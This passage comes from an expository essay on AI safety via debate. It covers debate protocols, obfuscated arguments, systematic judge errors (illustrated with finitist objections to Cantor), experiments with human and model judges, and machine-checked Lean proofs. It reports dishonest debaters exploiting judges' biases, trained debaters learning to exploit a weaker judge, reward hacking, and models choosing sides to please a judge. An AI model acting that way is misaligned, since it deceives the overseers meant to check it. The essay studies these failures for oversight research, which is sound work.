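Computer scientists already knew that every problem in the class PSPACE can be written in this form. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time, such as finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The debater defending the statement can force a win if it is true, and the opponent can if it is false. The judge runs H only once, at the end.

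The proof assumes that both debaters find their best moves, however hard these are to find, and that the judge carries out H without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

The assumption about the judge can fail even when H is as simple as testing a small number, though it is easy to overlook there. Many mathematicians used to count 1 as a prime. If the judge still does, an honest debater who says there are six primes below 16 will lose, because the opponent can keep choosing the part of the range that contains 1. The judge adds correctly and would test the other fifteen numbers correctly. Splitting the claim further cannot help, since the disagreement is about the definition of a prime.

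### Errors that a debater can look for

Suppose an argument has 100 leaf claims, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of being systematically wrong about each. The chance that the judge is right about all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that a dishonest debater has at least one leaf to exploit. With 1,000 leaves, that chance is above 99.99%.

These figures are too pessimistic if debaters cannot reach some of the leaves, or if a wrong verdict at some leaves would not change the final answer. They also depend on the errors being independent. If a judge's errors tend to occur together, fewer arguments contain an error, but those that do may contain several.

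Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. They expect judges' random errors to average out during training, presumably because a debater cannot rely on them. Training does not remove systematic errors, such as those about claims that play on people's biases or emotions. In their plan a model simulates the human judges, so systematic errors can arise because the people misjudge the world or because the model simulates the people inaccurately. They leave open how much error would be acceptable, and expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

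The original game cannot detect such an error. A debate ends when one side resigns because it does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge can assess the last statement correctly, but a judge with a firm false belief will not change their mind either.

### Rules against evasion and obscurity

Some dishonest tactics work because the judge sees only a small part of the argument. Some of the amateurs who sent Hodges refutations of Cantor wanted to allow whole numbers with infinitely many digits. A dishonest debater could use the same idea to argue that there is a complete list of the real numbers. One leaf would be that every infinite decimal corresponds to its own whole number, formed by writing the digits in the opposite direction. Another would be that every whole number has a place in the list 1, 2, 3, … . The first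 needs infinitely long whole numbers, while the second is true only of ordinary ones. A judge who sees just one leaf might accept it. Buhl and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, in which a debater defines a term differently in different subclaims.

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) introduced cross-examination, which counters the tactic of adjusting definitions to suit the leaf, the final claim that the judge checks. The honest debater may question a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate. The copy cannot adjust its definitions this way because it does not know which leaf the debate will reach. If the honest debater asks it whether a whole number can have infinitely many digits, either answer makes one of the two leaves false.

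Cross-examination helps an honest debater only if they know what to ask. When Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues had people debate physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that the honest debater could not locate. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Barnes and Christiano give an example that, in simplified form, goes like this. Both debaters know that a certain 617-digit number is the product of two primes, but neither knows the factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, picks some number X, and argues that there is no factor from 2 up to X and none between X and the square root. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factorise the number to find out which. The honest debater can prove in another way that the number is not prime, but the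 dishonest one can reply that this proof must also contain a mistake. Each side then accuses the other of a mistake that neither can locate. Here the judge might notice that factorising is much harder than checking the honest proof, but in the physics debates Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Checking steps at random helps little, because if one step in 100 is false, a judge who checks ten of them will miss it nine times out of ten.

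The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by allowing the honest debater unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols that do not need this assumption. In outline, one debater writes out a complete record of the reasoning, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the parts of the record it depends on. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgments does not grow with T. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, and they extend to human judgments that vary at random. For example, people could train a system to draft legal contracts of any length while reading only a small, fixed number of sentences from each.

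The main limitation is that the debaters must be able to write out all their reasoning in a form that people could check, given enough time. A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, extends the model to cases where they can't, and finds that natural recursive protocols run into obfuscated arguments again.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the critic an easier task. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the critic, called the estimator, assigns each a probability without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. Suppose a conclusion needs 20 subclaims to be true, and the estimator knows one is false but not which. If it gives each a probability of 95% and we treat the subclaims as independent, the conclusion is only about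 36% likely. If the prover cannot find the false subclaim either, it gains nothing on average by attacking one of these estimates.

The guarantee for prover–estimator debate depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small changes in the estimates do not change the verdict on the main claim. Long proofs seem unlikely to satisfy this assumption. If an estimator lowers the probability of each step in a 100-step proof from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 37%. Buhl and colleagues point out that prover–estimator debate also lacks the protection against shifting definitions that cross-examination provides.

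Each of these protocols still needs someone to judge the leaf claims. An obfuscated argument defeats an honest debater who cannot find the false step, even if the judge would recognise it immediately when shown it. Debate fails differently when the judge confidently rejects one of the honest debater's premises. The debater then knows exactly which claim is in dispute and has defined every term in it, so neither cross-examination nor more computing power will help.

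### When human judgment defines the right answer

In the doubly-efficient protocols, a leaf claim is a question to a black box that represents human judgment. Many well-known theorems about how a weak checker can verify a powerful prover's work are false when the computation includes such a box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two provers compete, but they treat the black box's answers as correct by definition. That assumption makes sense for contracts, because a clause's meaning depends on how people would interpret it.

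Defining the correct answer by human judgment makes less sense for a disputed theorem. If Leopold Kronecker were the source of that judgment, the protocol would efficiently find the verdict he would have reached by examining the whole argument himself. It would not return "yes" when asked whether there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and under the definition used in the theorem about the protocol, this would not be an error.

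Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also note that formal work on debate defines correctness by human judgments. Their alternative has one AI model and a person who can make mistakes. The person checks details one at a time, rejects the claim if a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. For instance, if a conference schedule must meet J requirements and breaks any of them, checking one at random has at least a 1/J chance of finding a problem.

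More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and the model always answers adequately, Zhang and colleagues' bound guarantees that a true claim passes ten checks with at least 82% probability. For fifty checks, the guarantee falls to 36%. If one necessary check concerns a premise the person always refuses to accept, the bound is zero. Their analysis also covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and a finitist may deny that a statement about completed infinite sets is either.

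### A debate about Cantor's theorem

Suppose Alice claims that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and Bob denies it. The judge is a finitist, who accepts rules that can continue without end but rejects actual infinity. Alice presents the diagonal argument, in which b is the number missing from the list. The table shows how the judge would respond to the main subclaims.

| Subclaim | The judge's response |
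|---|---|
| The number b differs from the nth number on the list in the nth digit. | Accepts it, and can test it for any n. |
| A number written only with 4s and 5s has just one decimal form. | Accepts it. |
| If a rule gives all the digits of all the listed numbers, another rule gives the digits of b. | Accepts it. |
| There is a set that contains all the whole numbers. | **Refuses it. The debate stalls here.** |
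| There is a set of all the real numbers, and we can compare its size with that of the set of whole numbers. | Refuses it, since it depends on the previous claim. |

Bob can grant Alice the first three subclaims and challenge the fourth, one of Zermelo's axioms, rather than argue about digits. Alice cannot split the axiom into smaller claims that the judge accepts or derive it from anything the judge already believes. The debate has reached the exact point of disagreement, and the judge decides it in Bob's favour. Repeating the debate will not change the result, because the judge's error is not random.

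A judge with different views would stop agreeing at a different point. René Baire denied that being given a set means being given all its subsets, so he could have accepted the set of whole numbers and still rejected the set of all real numbers.

A finitist can hold the judge's position consistently, so whether the judge has made a systematic error is itself disputed. Either way, a system that the judge rewards for winning will learn to deny that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, and to attack any argument that uses an infinite set.

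### What an honest debater can reply

Alice could instead claim only that the theorem follows from Zermelo's axioms. A proof from the axioms is a finite text, and even a finitist can check whether each line follows from earlier ones by the stated rules. But Alice has then given up her original claim, and the judge can accept the new one while believing that the axioms are false or meaningless. Every statement follows from contradictory axioms, so a conditional result is worth little without some reason to trust its premises. The debate's rules may also not allow this reply. If the only permitted answers are yes and no, Bob can still win by answering no.

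Another option is to model the disputed objects in terms the judge accepts. This worked for imaginary numbers with anyone who accepted the real numbers, but no such model exists for Cantor's whole theory. Alice can still reinterpret the one theorem by using the constructive version of Cantor's interval method, in which rules of calculation replace arbitrary real numbers and lists. A judge with Errett Bishop's standards could accept this.

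In exchange, Alice gives up the comparison of sizes. Each rule is a finite text, so there are no more rules than whole numbers, as Hadamard pointed out to his opponents. The reinterpreted theorem shows that no rule can list all the numbers that rules define, but not because there are too many such numbers. Alice should also tell the judge that she has changed what the words mean, since otherwise she is using the tactic that cross-examination is meant to expose.

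Alice could instead point to a consequence that the judge can check. Cantor's method gives a transcendental number, which Alice can calculate to as many digits as the judge likes and show to be different from any algebraic number the judge names. The judge still need not accept the premise, because false premises can have true consequences. Joseph Liouville had already constructed transcendental numbers in 1844 without using infinite sets, so the judge can accept that they exist and ignore Cantor's argument.

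Checkable consequences are more useful if the judge believes that the axioms are consistent. Suppose someone used infinite sets to prove Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture were false, a calculation could show that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. The axioms are strong enough to reproduce that calculation, so they would both prove and refute the conjecture. If they are consistent, the conjecture must be true, whether or not there are infinite sets. The same reasoning applies to any claim that every whole number has a property we can test by calculation. Alice could defend all such results while conceding that infinite sets may be a useful fiction. She would argue that the axioms are consistent because more than a century of use has produced no contradiction. Bob could answer her by finding a consequence of the axioms that calculation shows to be false, and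 the judge could recognise his success.

### Allowing for mistaken judges

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a debate protocol that works even if judges are wrong about a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which. One debater, Bob, may overrule the judge on any set of questions he chooses, as long as they make up no more than ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, the other debater, Alice, can win only if some argument for her claim holds up no matter which questions Bob overrules within that limit.

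Alice could still prove that some numbers are not algebraic, because Liouville's argument does not need infinite sets. But she would probably lose if she argued that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, because every argument for this uses an infinite set. Questions about infinite sets are a tiny fraction of the questions people normally answer, so Bob could overrule all of them.

The value of ε also depends on which questions we count. Judges might be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, but wrong about most of the questions that trained debaters put to them. Irving recognises that debaters might concentrate on strange questions, so a low error rate on ordinary questions would not be enough for safety.

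In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. As a pessimistic analogy, he suggested a debate about whether a certain computer program ever stops. The relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob might be able to overrule every one of them. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he suggested increasing ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then reducing it slightly. He admitted that this was not a great solution. It would set ε by how much the system can tolerate rather than by how often judges are wrong.

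Mistaken verdicts can do more damage when a system has to learn from them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know in advance how the judge decides and who see only the verdicts, never the correct answers. For some problems, the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes when k is large. These are worst-case results, so many problems may be easier. But Lechner and colleagues also assume a limit on the number of wrong verdicts, and a judge who always rejects the same premise will keep giving wrong verdicts for as long as the question comes up.

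### Adding more judges

A jury can correct errors that its members do not share. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the chance that a majority is right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

or about 65%. With 101 such judges it is about 98%. This is an example of a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. As *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) notes, it assumes that there is an objectively correct answer, that the jurors are independent, and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of three judges is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

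In the example with 100 leaf claims, using three judges would greatly reduce the danger if their errors were independent. If each judge is wrong about 1% of the leaves, a majority is wrong about only 0.03% of them, and the chance that at least one leaf is exploitable drops from 63% to about 3%. But if all three judges are wrong about the same leaves, the chance remains 63%.

Judges often share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the majority vote of nine language models was right 72% of the time. Condorcet's theorem predicts about 94% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

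*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, examines how debaters could learn to exploit a judge's biases, which is called judge hacking. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve an error that most jurors share, however large the jury is.

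They consider it crucial how a jury performs on the worst claim a debater can steer it towards, not just on average. A jury might be right about 99% of leaf claims and still be reliably wrong about the one that decides the debate. Carro and colleagues list four questions that Voudouris and his co-authors leave open: how to calibrate jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate before voting, and whether to combine people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues tested versions of all four, but their debaters argued for assigned statements and could not search for the jury's weakest point.

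A diverse jury helps most when errors come from gaps in what each juror knows. It helps less when jurors reject a premise, as the 1905 letters about Ernst Zermelo's proof show. Émile Borel, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue would have voted against the axiom of choice and Jacques Hadamard for it, although all four were experts who understood the proof. A jury of modern mathematicians would probably accept the axiom, while a jury of intuitionists would reject it.

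## Experiments with judges who begin with the wrong belief

The protocols in the previous section take the judge's beliefs as given. Researchers can test whether a debate changes those beliefs by asking judges for their answers before and after it. Many earlier experiments instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. According to Carro and colleagues, Julian Michael and others found in 2023 that debate worked better than advice from a single expert when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others found that without hidden information, debate did not reliably do better than asking the judge directly. But a judge who starts with a false belief has to give up that belief as well as learn the missing fact.

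### Guesses about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues recruited people online and analysed responses from 507 of them. They picked ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between two general statements about one of these, for example that humans have, or have not, built aircraft that fly faster than sound. The researchers then grouped participants by whether this general belief was true or false. Where one group was much larger, they removed some of its responses at random to roughly balance the two.

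Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One statement about aircraft was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. A false general belief makes the false specific statement more plausible but doesn't imply it. People's general and specific answers matched about 67% of the time.

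The judges then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned to one specific statement, and answered again. The debaters did not know what the judge believed. Each had to argue consistently with the matching general statement, so the debater on the false side had to deny that supersonic airliners worked. In one debate, the debater on the true side cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This reasoning is valid but starts from a false premise, and a judge who believes the premise has no reason to object to the inference.

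### How many people changed their minds

Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 38 (41.3%) gave the right specific answer before the debate and 53 (57.6%) gave it afterwards. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests, against a threshold of 0.05). But 57.6% is not a high score when there are only two possible answers, since 92 coin tosses would give at least 53 heads about 9% of the time.

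The low starting score may also exaggerate the benefit. The study's other four groups began with between 50% and 52% right, so this group may have started with some unlucky guesses, which tend to improve when people answer again. Two of the other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it. Among the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the sixteen in the main group but better supported, since 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it.

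In the main group, people with a false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but that change was not significant after correction, and 25 of the 45 still gave the wrong answer at the end. They also had more wrong answers to correct, since 36 of them began with the wrong specific answer, compared with 18 of the people with a true general belief. The debates corrected 13 of the 36 (36%) and 6 of the 18 (33%), so there is no sign that they worked better on people whose general belief was false.

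Another 80 people questioned a single adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers assigned to defend either the true or the false statement. Accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. In the main debate group, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. People changed their answers more often with a single adviser (34 of 80) than after a debate (23 of 92), but slightly more of the changes with a single adviser were from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Because the single adviser often defended the wrong answer, it is a weak baseline, and the comparison mainly shows that hearing an opponent protects people from a persuasive adviser that is wrong.

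Someone who has given up a false general belief should also do better on related questions. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. After the debate about 1970s policy, for example, they asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 51% on the debated question before the debate and 58% on the related question afterward, and the 58% was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers still suggest that the benefit carries over, because people did about as well on related questions as on the debated ones. This evidence is weak, because their estimate allows for a difference of up to 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

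### Votes and discussions

Voting helped. Afterwards, the researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority's answer as the group's. The groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes counted in proportion to each person's confidence, the figures were 46% and 65%. Both gains were significant, but weighting the votes changed the final score of only two of the 72 groups.

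As the theory of juries predicts, a majority vote did not remove errors that most members shared. Groups in which most members had a false general belief were right 42% of the time after the debate, compared with 83% for the other groups.

Discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another group, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that defended opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance.

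### Models as judges

If a developer trained a system by debate, models would probably have to judge most of the debates, because people are too slow. Carro and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with models as judges. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the researchers also ran versions whose instructions gave the judge a true or false general belief. The table shows the percentage of questions the judges answered correctly before and after a debate.

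| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 → 79 | 13 → 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 → 90 | 17 → 6 |
| GPT-4o | 86 → 85 | 18 → 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 → 96 | 6 → 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 → 91 | 4 → 20 |

Among the judges with no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Among the judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, while GPT-5.2 got worse. People with a false general belief ended at 44%, much better than any of these models.

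It is doubtful, though, that the right-hand column measures belief. Each model was instructed to answer authentically from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept giving the wrong answer may just have been playing its assigned role.

Smaller models had the more basic problem of favoring the argument they read first. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first, but only 42% of the time when it came second. With this judge, speaking first would help a debater more than arguing for the correct answer.

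The researchers also let panels of model judges discuss the debates. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8% of the time. Minority judges assigned a true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those assigned a false belief adopted it 18% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%. Carro and colleagues think this could challenge a claim central to the original debate proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

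The evidence that correct minorities give way more often than incorrect ones is thin. In panels of three, the difference was not significant after correction. In panels made up of different models, incorrect minorities gave way more often. In mixed panels of seven, they did so 28% of the time, compared with 11% for correct minorities, and discussion raised overall accuracy from 58% to 64%. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. A mixture of judges therefore seems to help, but the researchers also gave the mixed judges different demographic descriptions, so we cannot tell which kind of variety mattered. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy.

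### Sceptics and COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that home-made cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim using cited sources, and the judge could question them between rounds.

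Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. Over 448 sessions with a single adviser, which was right about half the time, it went from 61% to 60%. Rahman and colleagues summarise the benefit of debate as the margin by which judges did better after a debate than after a session with the adviser, which was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The margin for sceptics was not significant. Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups, and the margins differ because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

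The sceptics were right about 62% of the claims before any debate, almost as often as the mainstream judges (64%). Their general scepticism about COVID-19 thus had little effect on their accuracy on specific claims, and most of them began a typical debate with the right answer.

A judge's confidence in a wrong answer is a better measure of how much a debate has to overcome. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers when the judge's confidence was low (up to 40 out of 100), 50% when it was moderate, and 33% when it was above 70. Only about a dozen wrong answers were in the lowest range, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but we would expect a decline if firmly held errors are harder to correct.

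Even so, many of these judges were easily persuaded. When the single adviser defended the answer they had not chosen, 75% of judges who had chosen the wrong answer switched, as did 51% of those who had chosen the right one.

Rahman and colleagues also gave models the personal profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of such judges. After a debate, these models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. In the study of unfamiliar technology, models with assigned beliefs did no better than people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the assigned beliefs may have overridden the models' knowledge more in one study than in the other.

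### Judges who trust the system they are checking

A judge may have no opinion about the topic and still expect the AI system to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its own answers were right 75% of the time.

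In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them also read an argument for each side before the conversation, which amounts to a very short debate. Reading the arguments did not significantly change how much they improved overall, but an unplanned analysis found that it made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

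The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The group with suggestions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%. Ten people who did the research without any AI help also scored 73%.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who stood to earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for one claim in an answer may have made people more confident in the whole answer. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, just as most of Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was correct.

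The judges had reason to place some trust in the source, since it was right three times out of four. But that trust did not help them find the wrong answers, and finding them is the main purpose of oversight.

### Debaters with opinions, and debaters in training

The debaters may have beliefs too. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked four models questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. The researchers reworded each question and kept the 145 on which every model stuck to its view. Before some of the debates, they described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often abandoned their own view and took the judge's side, but rarely did so without a description of the judge. If debaters could always choose their sides, a judge like Leopold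 Kronecker might never hear the case for infinite sets.

The models also won more often when they defended their own views. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Another explanation is that the judge shared the models' views. The judge was also a language model, and when both sides argued simultaneously, it chose the same answer to a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating. If language models tend to share opinions, a model that defends its own view will usually be defending the judge's view too. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment cannot show whether debate favours the truth.

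All these experiments used existing models without training them to win. Debaters trained to win can learn what a particular judge finds convincing. Carro and colleagues mention several attempts to train debaters. In 2024 Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained by debating copies of themselves. In 2026 a team including Jacob Pfau trained debaters on mathematical problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model. Accuracy improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A system can give more right answers on average while still winning some debates by deception.

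Kenton and others reported in 2026 that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method in which a model learns from another model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers intended. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal found that same year that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

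### What separates these judges from Cantor's critics

The people who judged debates about unfamiliar technology were mostly guessing beforehand, with an average confidence of 58 out of 100 in the main debate group. Carro and colleagues chose such topics partly because they wanted judges with weak prior beliefs. William Frend, by contrast, had written a textbook based on his view of number and knew which theorems he would have to give up. None of the studies selected judges for having a worked-out theory of the subject. If firmly held errors are harder to correct, as the COVID-19 results suggest, debate would probably do worse against a commitment like Frend's than these averages imply.

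The questions also differed in whether their answers could be looked up. Someone who believes that no supersonic airliner ever worked has to explain away Concorde, and can check this after the experiment, but Kronecker could not have looked up whether there is a set of all real numbers. In this respect the experiments are closer to Bombelli's cubic, whose solution anyone could check by substitution, than to the dispute over Cantor's sets.

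Mathematics might be easier to judge in one respect, because a judge can check each step of a short proof personally. Participants in the technology study were not allowed to look anything up, so they often had to decide which debater's factual claims to trust. Debate might therefore correct more errors about the steps of a proof than it did about aircraft, but it might still fail when the judge refuses to accept a premise.

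### An experiment with surprising theorems

None of the four studies described in detail here asked a judge to assess a mathematical proof. A new experiment could do this by adapting the belief-bias experiments, replacing the syllogisms with proofs and adding debates. Cantor's diagonal argument could be the valid proof with an unbelievable conclusion, and Kempe's argument the invalid proof with a believable one. Judges would have to assess the argument separately from the theorem, since the theorem Kempe tried to prove is true.

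The valid proofs should include some with surprising conclusions but no disputed premises. For example, in a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is just over 50%, if all 365 birthdays are equally likely. Many people guess a far lower chance, but the proof only multiplies fractions. Comparing judges' responses to this proof and to Cantor's theorem would help separate surprise at a conclusion from refusal to accept infinite sets.

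Before seeing a proof, judges would say whether they believed the theorem and how confident they were. Afterwards they would answer separate questions about whether each line follows, whether they accept each premise, and whether they believe the conclusion. These questions would distinguish a judge who says that the diagonal number might be on the list, which is a mistake that a debate should be able to correct, from one who accepts that every line follows but rejects the premise that there is a set of all real numbers. A simple score of right and wrong answers would treat the two judges alike.

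The researchers would randomly assign judges to read the proof alone, read it with a debate, or question a single adviser about it. A fourth group would answer twice without seeing the proof, to show how much answers change without it. The debaters should be trained to win and know the judge's first answer, so that the experiment also tests for judge hacking. If judges changed their answers about as often as the 324 people in the technology study, each group would need about 190 judges for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of ten points. Comparing the groups with one another would require more judges.

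Most volunteers would have no settled view about infinite sets, so the researchers should also recruit some finitists and intuitionists. Because there are few of them, long interviews would probably reveal more than statistics. The researchers could also question all the judges again a few weeks later, to distinguish those who had changed their minds from those who had only run out of objections.

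## Machine-checked proofs and what people still have to judge

People who check a proof can get tired, trust a famous name, or stop looking for mistakes once they like the conclusion. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof in a formal language, has none of these weaknesses. In autumn 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic released machine-checked proofs of three famous results. Mathematicians still had to decide whether to trust the program, whether the formal statements expressed the intended results, and whether to accept the axioms. They also had to work out why the results were true, which no program had explained.

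In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and could say only that they were 99% certain of it. Hales then organised a computer check, which took until 2014. His *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

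### A one-line theorem in Lean

All three of the 2026 proofs use the proof assistant Lean. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* illustrates it with a tiny theorem, which one can write like this:

`theorem swap {p q : Prop} : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun pair => ⟨pair.right, pair.left⟩`

The part before `:=` names the theorem and gives its formal statement: for any statements p and q, if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. The part after `:=` is the proof term, an expression that represents the whole proof.

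In Lean, a proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The term above is such a function. It takes a pair and returns a new one with the two parts swapped.

A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that the term has the form the statement requires. Here the function must return a pair whose first part proves q and whose second part proves p, and it does. If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, the first part would have proved p instead of q, and the kernel would have rejected the term. The check does not depend on what p and q mean, and Moritz Pasch had demanded the same of geometrical proofs in 1882.

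Longer proofs work the same way but also use definitions and earlier theorems. Hardly anyone writes a long proof term by hand. Authors usually give Lean short commands, such as one that splits a goal into two parts, and the part of Lean outside the kernel builds a term from them. That part is large and complicated, but a mistake in it shouldn't make Lean accept an invalid proof, because the kernel checks the finished term.

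### The axioms behind a verdict

The swapping theorem needs no axioms. Its proof is a construction, which L. E. J. Brouwer would have accepted. Most theorems do need axioms, and Lean can list every one a proof depends on. Under the guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, an acceptable proof may use only three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as the different pairs of whole numbers that all represent −1. The third is the axiom of choice.

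Lean's axioms include the axiom of choice, and its library uses Radu Diaconescu's argument to derive the law of excluded middle from them. A proof that passes the check may therefore use both choice, which Henri Lebesgue rejected, and excluded middle, which Brouwer rejected. Finitists also object to completed infinite collections, which Lean allows through its basic rules and so does not list among its axioms. A successful check shows that a statement follows from Lean's rules and axioms, and a critic can accept that and still reject the statement.

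### Whether to trust the checker

The list of axioms also helps to expose fake proofs. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a proof a few lines long that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a mismatch between the logical definition of a function that cuts a piece out of a text and its compiled version. By definition, a piece from an impossibly distant position is empty, but the compiled program returned the entire text. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

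The fault was outside the kernel. The proof worked only because it told Lean to trust the result of a compiled program, and this instruction appeared on the list as a fourth axiom. Anyone who read the list would have been suspicious. But the kernel is software too. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London mentions a recent kernel bug that could have let a false proof through.

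Other programmers have written their own kernels, some in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. They could still share a flaw if Lean's underlying logic were inconsistent. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory, so it is another relative consistency result and would not reassure someone who doubts set theory.

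### The Riemann Hypothesis

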